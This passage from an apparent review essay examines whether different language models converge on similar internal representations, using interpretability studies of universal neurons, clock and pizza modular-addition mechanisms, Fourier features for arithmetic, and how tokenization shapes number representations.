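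If researchers allow any reversible linear change when comparing two models' representations, including one that stretches some directions more than others, a match can become trivial. With 1,000 sentences and 4,096 values per sentence, such a change can generally make the representations match exactly, whatever the models have learned. If researchers allow only changes that preserve every distance, real models will almost certainly fail to match. CKA and nearest-neighbour overlap fall between these extremes, since rotation, shifting and uniform enlargement leave both scores unchanged.

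The meaning of the hypothesis has therefore depended on the choice of measure. Shi and colleagues similarly note that the original claim implies agreement on all distances, while the main evidence for it concerns only neighbours. The results support convergence on neighbours much better than convergence on all distances.

### Individual neurons and different architectures

Similar representations could also mean that individual neurons match. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) looked for neurons that respond to the same inputs in five separately trained copies of GPT-2. For each neuron, the researchers found the highest correlation with any neuron in each other copy, then subtracted the highest correlation found after randomly mixing that copy's neurons together, to allow for chance. They counted a neuron as universal if this difference averaged more than 0.5 across the other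 copies. Universal neurons made up 4.16% of the neurons in GPT-2 small, 1.23% in GPT-2 medium and 1.26% in Pythia-160M.

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed five copies of GPT-2 small through training. Comparing one pair of copies at a time, they found that universal neurons rose from 4.74% of all neurons after 100,000 steps to 5.71% after 300,000, and over 80% stayed universal from one checkpoint to the next. Switching off all the universal neurons changed the model's predictions far more than switching off all the others. Taken literally, this means about 94% of the neurons hardly matter, which is surprising enough that the experiment needs to be replicated.

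Most neurons had no close counterpart even in another copy of the same model, so models from different companies are unlikely to match neuron by neuron. This is consistent with the evidence of shared neighbours, because two models can encode the same relations across different neurons.

Architecture seems to matter less than release date or model family. *What Makes Two Language Models Think Alike?*, by Jalouzot, Pallier and colleagues, compared 43 language models from ten families, including transformers, recurrent networks and state-space models such as Mamba. The study used about 7,700 sentences that varied in 12 linguistic features, such as word frequency and the type of relative clause, and measured how much each feature affected the distances between sentences in each layer. These effects were most alike in models that had similar release dates or came from the same family. Architecture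 explained little more once the researchers accounted for other properties.

Models released around the same time also tend to have similar training data and preparation for benchmarks, so common ancestry and benchmark pressure could explain the result as well as convergence on reality could. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) gives another reason to suspect that shared training text is the cause. Three of the four models it examined grouped related concepts together, but only one reliably grouped synonyms. This suggests the models learned which words occur together more than what the words mean.

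### From shared representations to abilities

Some experiments show that one network can use another's representations. Huh and colleagues describe work in which researchers joined the early layers of one image model to the later layers of another through a simple learned connection, and the combined model still performed well. Other researchers connected an image model to a language model with a single linear layer, and the pair could caption pictures and answer questions about them. This is stronger evidence than a similarity score because the second network had to use the first one's representations. The learned connection may account for part of the result, though, and the first network might have used the same information quite differently.

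How a network uses an internal state also bears on what the state represents. Landau and Keren (2026) explain this in *The Concept of Representation in ML* with an old problem from philosophy. If a state becomes active when an animal sees a dog, but also when it sees a horse in bad light, we can't tell from the correlation alone whether the state means "dog" or "dog or badly lit horse". Many philosophers answer by asking what the state is for and how the rest of the system uses it. Landau and Keren conclude that researchers should study the role representations play in particular tasks, including which components read them.

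Two models might both represent 556 as close to 557 and far from 12. This might make it easier for each to learn a procedure for addition. But they could still add in different ways, and either could lack such a procedure. GPT-2 and Pythia probably both represent the names in a sentence, yet Sun and Toneva's Congruity test suggests that they pick out the right name in different ways.

Two models with similar representations may also gain an ability at different sizes. If A's later layers learn to use its representations of numbers at 7 billion parameters and B's only at 30 billion, their scores will jump at different points even if their representations grow steadily more similar. A researcher could test whether B uses the same information by taking A's representation of a digit, converting it into B's format and patching it into B during a sum. If the matching digit of B's answer changed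 as expected, B would be using the same information for the same purpose, though perhaps not by the same steps.

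## How different models come to represent numbers

Numbers are a good test of whether similar representations serve the same function, because researchers know what a useful representation of a number should contain. They can also train models on text or sums they choose, change one thing at a time and inspect the result.

### Periodic features

A language model stores an embedding for every token, the list of values it starts from when it processes that token. Suppose one value in the embedding of each number n is cos(2πn/10). This value repeats every ten numbers, so it is the same for 7, 17 and 347. If another value is sin(2πn/10), the two together place the numbers on a circle with ten positions, one for each last digit.

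Researchers call this a periodic feature, here with period 10. A feature with period 2 separates even numbers from odd ones, and one with period 5 gives the remainder after division by 5. Together, these two features determine the last digit. For example, an odd number that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5 must end in 7.

Researchers find such features with a Fourier transform, which expresses how embeddings change from one number to the next as a sum of waves with different periods. A spike at period 10 means that an unusually large part of the change repeats every ten numbers.

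### The clock and the pizza

Circles are convenient for modular addition, which keeps only the remainder after dividing a sum by a fixed number. On a 12-hour clock, a three-hour meeting that starts at 10 ends at 1, because 13 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 12. In 2023, Neel Nanda and others found that a small transformer trained on modular addition placed the two numbers on a circle, added their angles and read off the answer.

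Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59. Some seemed to use the clock method, but others found the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle. The midpoints of all pairs with the same answer lie on one line through the centre, so a network can find the answer from the narrow slice that contains the midpoint. The researchers named this the pizza method after these slices.

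The two methods give a possible answer c these scores, where a and b are the numbers to add and w is the angle between neighbouring numbers:

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Both scores are normally highest for the right answer, but the pizza score has an extra factor that shrinks when a and b are nearly opposite each other. On a 12-hour dial, the factor is 0.97 for 12 + 1 and 0.26 for 10 + 3, although both sums come to 1. For 1 + 7 it is zero, because the midpoint is the centre of the circle and lies in no slice. Networks reduce this problem by using several circles that arrange the numbers in different orders. One pizza network got 32.8% of sums right when restricted to a single circle, compared with 91.4% with three.

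Which method a network learned depended on its design. The clock has to multiply values from the two inputs, which attention makes possible, while the pizza needs only absolute values, which an MLP can easily compute. Zhong and colleagues varied how much of a network's attention was learned and how much was fixed. Networks with mostly fixed attention tended to use the pizza, and those with mostly learned attention tended to use the clock, with a sharp transition in between. All the networks in this comparison answered every test question correctly, so the two methods could not be told apart by test scores. Only about a third of the one-layer networks arranged the numbers in clean circles.

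Later studies dispute that the clock and the pizza are different algorithms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) describes both as versions of one procedure related to the Chinese remainder theorem. By that theorem, the remainders after division by 7 and 13 identify any number below 91. If the remainders are 3 and 10, for instance, the number must be 10. Similarly, each group of neurons in the networks narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and several groups together leave only one. The sets are approximate because a prime modulus like 59 does not split into smaller factors.

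Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, then examined hundreds of trained networks and found the pizza's pattern in supposed clock networks too, including one that Zhong's team had published. They argue that the pure clock does not arise naturally in such networks. Still, the distance between a and b affected the answer scores much more in Zhong's example pizza network than in the example clock network. These networks therefore converge on one algorithm, broadly described, but the design of their attention affects which version of it they learn.

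### How language models add

Language models seem to use periodic features for addition, even though ordinary addition does not wrap around like a clock. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, fine-tuned GPT-2 XL to add two numbers up to 260, and it reached 99.7% accuracy. When the model added 15 and 93, some of its components favoured numbers near 108, while others favoured even numbers or numbers ending in 8. Together, these effects singled out 108.

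The researchers tested this by removing waves of certain periods from the components' outputs. Removing the long waves from the MLPs' outputs reduced accuracy to 35.9%, and the model's answers were often off by 10, 50 or 100 but had the right last digit. Removing the short waves from the attention layers' outputs reduced accuracy to 78.4%, with errors smaller than 6. The long waves therefore supplied the rough size of the answer, and the short waves supplied the exact last digit.

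Pretraining made a large difference. A copy of GPT-2 XL trained from scratch on sums alone had no such spikes and reached 94.4% accuracy, and its wrong answers were often off by one. The smaller GPT-2 got only 54% right when trained this way. But when it started with number embeddings from a pretrained model and everything else random, it got every test sum right with all five seeds. This is good evidence that representations learned from text can make addition easier to learn.

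Zhou and colleagues also suspected that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used periodic features, because their wrong answers were always off by a multiple of 10. This is weak evidence, since a model that adds column by column and drops a carry would also be off by a multiple of 10.

Open models provide more direct evidence. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B add numbers below 100. All three represented numbers on a helix, which combines a straight line for size with circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. Replacing GPT-J's internal values for a number with a helix fitted to them preserved most of their effect on the answer. In GPT-J, a few attention heads brought together the helices for the two numbers being added, MLPs in layers 14 to 18 built a helix for the sum, and later layers turned it into an answer.

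Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the clock algorithm, but they could not isolate the step that combines the two angles. The helix for the sum also had less effect in Llama than in the other models, so Llama may partly use another method. Nikankin and others had earlier concluded that language models add with a collection of rules of thumb, each carried out by particular neurons, instead of one algorithm. The two accounts may overlap, because a neuron that responds to even sums looks like a rule of thumb on its own but could be part of a periodic calculation with other neurons.

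Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found neurons of this kind in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the model questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model added 6 and 8 to get 14, using the same periodic features as in ordinary sums, and only later converted 14 into February. It did not move six places around a circle of 12, even though it represents the months on one. When the researchers patched the internal result of 6 + 8 into a different question about months, the model tended to answer "February".

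Llama used the same 28 neurons in one layer for sums, months, weekdays and hours. One mechanism can therefore support several abilities in the same model. Llama also represented the months in a circle but did not use that circle for the calculation, so a representation can be misleading about how a model calculates.

### Spikes in almost everything

The studies of pretrained models did not settle where the periodic features came from or whether a spike showed that a model could use them. Fu and colleagues took up both questions in the paper that compares number representations to the evolution of eyes. Every system they examined that was trained on ordinary language had spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10. These systems included transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, non-transformer models such as Mamba, and the older methods GloVe and FastText, which produce only word embeddings.

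The same spikes appeared when the researchers used no model and just counted how often each number occurred in the training text, probably because people write round numbers such as 50 and 200 more often than their neighbours. A pattern already present in raw counts need not reflect any understanding of numbers, so it is weak support for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, even when very different models share it.

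Fu and colleagues then tested whether a linear probe could read a number's remainder from its embedding. They reported the results as Cohen's κ, scaled so that 0 is guessing and 100 is a perfect probe. A κ of 85 for the last digit means the probe got about 87% of last digits right.

The models compared had about 300 million parameters, and all were trained on 10 billion tokens of the same educational web text. The transformer scored 85 for the last digit. An LSTM, an older design that reads one token at a time and updates a memory, scored near zero, as did the raw counts. Yet the LSTM's spike at period 10 was larger than the transformer's.

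### Why a spike is not enough

To see how this can happen, group the numbers by their remainder after division by T. With T = 10, one group contains 7, 17, 27 and every other number that ends in 7. Fu and colleagues proved that

(1/T) Σ |μ_r − μ|² = Φ_T / N

where μ_r is the average embedding of the group with remainder r, μ is the average over all N numbers, and Φ_T is the total strength of the waves that repeat every T numbers. The left side measures how far apart the group averages are. Without a spike, the averages coincide, and the kind of linear probe they used has nothing to separate. But the formula does not include how widely the numbers within each group are scattered.

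A simplified version of their proof shows why the scatter matters. Suppose each number from 0 to 999 is embedded as a single value equal to its last digit plus 0.001 times the number formed by its other digits. For 347, this gives 7 + 0.001 × 34, or 7.034. Numbers ending in 7 then lie between 7 and 7.1, so a probe can easily separate them from numbers ending in 8.

If we multiply the rest of the number by 100 instead, 347 becomes 7 + 100 × 34, or 3,407. The averages for numbers ending in 7 and in 8 are still exactly 1 apart, so the spike is the same size. But the numbers now lie along the line in order from 0 to 999, so their last digits repeat 0 through 9. A linear probe can divide the line into at most ten stretches, and any long stretch contains every last digit about equally often, so no linear probe can get more than 10.9% right.

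The LSTM had this problem in many dimensions. Its groups had different averages, but numbers within each group varied so much in the directions where the averages differed that the groups overlapped. On a standard measure of how well a linear probe can separate groups, the LSTM's groups scored about a hundred times lower than the transformer's.

### Changing the text and the design

Fu and colleagues changed the transformer's training in several ways to find out what made the remainders readable. The spikes remained in every version, but the probe scores differed widely.

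| Change to the transformer's training | κ for the last digit |
|---|---|
| None | 85.4 |
| Each number can interact with at most seven others | 77.2 |
| Text cut into pieces of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| Numbers cannot interact with each other | 45.0 |
| Text cut into pieces of two tokens | 40.6 |
| Numbers swapped between texts | 28.8 |
| Every number replaced at random, with frequencies unchanged | Near 0 |

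In the swapped version, the researchers replaced the numbers in each text with a run of numbers from elsewhere in the collection. The new numbers still followed one another in realistic sequences but no longer matched the words around them. The drop from 85.4 to 28.8 shows that the model had learned a good deal about numbers from those words. Other numbers in the text and a longer context also helped. Frequencies alone produced the spikes but not readable remainders.

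*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) explains mathematically how ordinary text can produce such shapes. It shows that how often two months occur together in text depends only on how far apart they are in the year, and proves that this regularity leads word embeddings to arrange the months in a circle. The circle remains when sentences that mention two months are removed, because other words also vary with the time of year. Two companies' models could therefore learn the same circle from entirely different sentences.

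The model's design and the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the parameters during training, also mattered. Fu and colleagues compared two optimizers, Muon and AdamW. The transformer scored 85.4 with Muon and 72.1 with AdamW, while Mamba-2 scored 76.7 with Muon and 80.1 with AdamW, so neither optimizer was better for both models. The LSTM, which scored near zero, was trained with AdamW, so it is fairer to compare it with the transformer's score of 72.1.

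Adding residual connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output, fixed the LSTM's failure. Its score rose to 39 for the last digit and to 85 for telling even numbers from odd ones. Most current language models have such connections, which may help explain why their number representations are alike.

In eight pretrained models, from GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion, the probes recovered remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly. Remainders after division by 7 were much harder to recover, and only DeepSeek-V3 scored well, at 84. For division by 3, the score was 34 in Llama 3.2 1B, 74 in Llama 3.2 3B and almost 100 in Llama 3 8B. These models also differ in their training, so size may not be the only cause.

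Benchmark pressure probably doesn't explain the basic pattern. Fu and colleagues trained their own models on general web text without preparing them for any test, and the older word embeddings were never meant to answer benchmark questions. The evidence points to shared text, a shared way of writing numbers and similar designs.

### When addition is the only training

Fu and colleagues also trained transformers from scratch only on addition. One set learned sums of numbers with up to nine digits, and another learned sums in which neither the numbers nor the answer went above 999. They trained each set with both optimizers and two seeds.

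On the longer sums, both optimizers produced spikes at the expected periods and nearly perfect probe scores for 2, 5 and 10. On the shorter sums, results depended on the optimizer and seed. Muon produced spikes at unrelated periods. With AdamW, one run suddenly began to solve new sums late in training and the other never did. The probes stayed near chance.

The difference comes from how the tokenizer splits numbers. It turns each number up to 999 into one token and cuts longer numbers into blocks of three digits. To add 412,785 and 236,640, the model has to work with these blocks:

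| | First block | Last block |
|---|---|---|
| First number | 412 | 785 |
| Second number | 236 | 640 |
| Carry from the block to the right | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 649 | 1,425 |
| Token the model must write | 649 | 425 |

The last blocks add up to 1,425, but the model must write 425, which is the remainder after division by 1,000. Each block of the answer follows the rule

c = (a + b + carry) mod 1000

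where a and b are the matching blocks of the two numbers, and "mod 1000" means the remainder after division by 1,000. Since 2, 5 and 10 all divide 1,000, that remainder also determines the remainders for 2, 5 and 10. In this example, 425 is odd and divisible by 5, just like 1,425. These models also used the same embeddings to read numbers and to choose answers, so the need to get remainders right acted directly on the embeddings.

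A sum like 412 + 236 = 648 doesn't pass 999, so nothing wraps around. The model can treat the numbers as lengths, memorise the sums or find some other method, and training does not favour remainders. Fu and colleagues tested this explanation by training models on six-digit sums with two tokenizers. Although the numbers were equally long in both cases, the features appeared only when the tokenizer split them into blocks of three digits, and not when it gave most numbers a single token.

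Fu and colleagues also changed the number base. Models trained on sums in base 10 had readable remainders for 2, 5 and 10, and those trained in base 15 had them for 3, 5 and 15. In base 16, the spikes fell at arbitrary periods and the probes stayed at chance. They suggest this is because 10 and 15 are each the product of two different primes, while 16 is a power of 2. The explanation is plausible, but the base-16 result shows that remainder problems do not always lead to readable remainders.

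### Reading and writing numbers in pieces

A tokenizer affects both how a model reads numbers and how it writes them. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (*When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, 2026) separated these effects by training small transformers on three-digit addition. Some models read and wrote whole numbers, some read and wrote single digits, and others used one format for reading and the other for writing.

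How a model wrote its answer mattered much more than how it read the question. Models that wrote single digits learned reliably across ten seeds, while those that wrote whole numbers often did not. A model that writes 578 as three digits gets a separate training signal for each digit, rather than the single signal it would get from writing the number as one token.

The internal calculations differed too. The models wrote digits in reverse order, starting with the units. Just before the answer began, probes could find only the units digit in models that wrote digit by digit, but all three digits in models that wrote whole numbers. Two models can therefore give the same sum but work out its digits at different times.

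Differences in how models tokenize numbers matter when comparing models from different companies. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 encode each number up to 999 as a single token, while Qwen 2 and Gemma 2 encode every digit separately. Baeumel and colleagues reviewed 120 recent papers on numerical reasoning and found that 69% compared models with different number tokenizers without reporting the difference. Some reported gaps in arithmetic ability may partly reflect differences in tokenization.

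The format can also affect whether a model learns to carry. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) describes a small transformer trained to multiply four-digit numbers, with a space before each digit of the answer. The model used the position of each space to store the number carried into the next digit. The paper suggests that studies found large pretrained models using rules of thumb instead because ordinary text had never required those models to carry systematically. But *The Shape of Addition* (2026) reports that when language models add several numbers, their internal states group first by the digit they are about to write and then by the incoming carry. So some pretrained models seem to track carries, at least in this task.

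### Shared patterns and shared functions

In the addition example, we would learn little from finding a spike at period 10 in both models A and B, because counting the numbers in their training text would give the same spike. Being able to read the last digit from both models would be a more meaningful similarity. Even then, the models could use those digits in different ways, or not use them at all, as with Llama and its circle of months.

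The addition experiments also suggest when benchmark pressure might make models similar internally. If both companies add long sums to their training, and their tokenizers split numbers into the same blocks, fewer solutions work, and A and B may well learn similar features. Adding short sums could raise both scores but leave the models quite different internally. Shared pressure can therefore produce the same surface pattern without the same function, though a task that constrains the solution tightly enough can produce both. So far, the evidence for this contrast comes from fairly small models, with only two seeds per setting.

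Some evidence suggests that readable remainders help a model learn to add. Fu and colleagues pretrained one transformer on the original text and another on text with randomly replaced numbers, then fine-tuned both on six-digit and nine-digit sums. The first learned much faster. But random replacement also removed everything else a model could learn about numbers from the text, so the remainders may not be the only reason.

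These findings don't explain why addition scores jump. As Fu and colleagues trained their transformer on ordinary text, both the spikes and the probe scores grew smoothly from the start. Their study is mainly evidence about why models become similar. A smoothly improving feature could still contribute to a jump under exact-match scoring. To test that, researchers would have to track the features and the addition scores together across models of many sizes.
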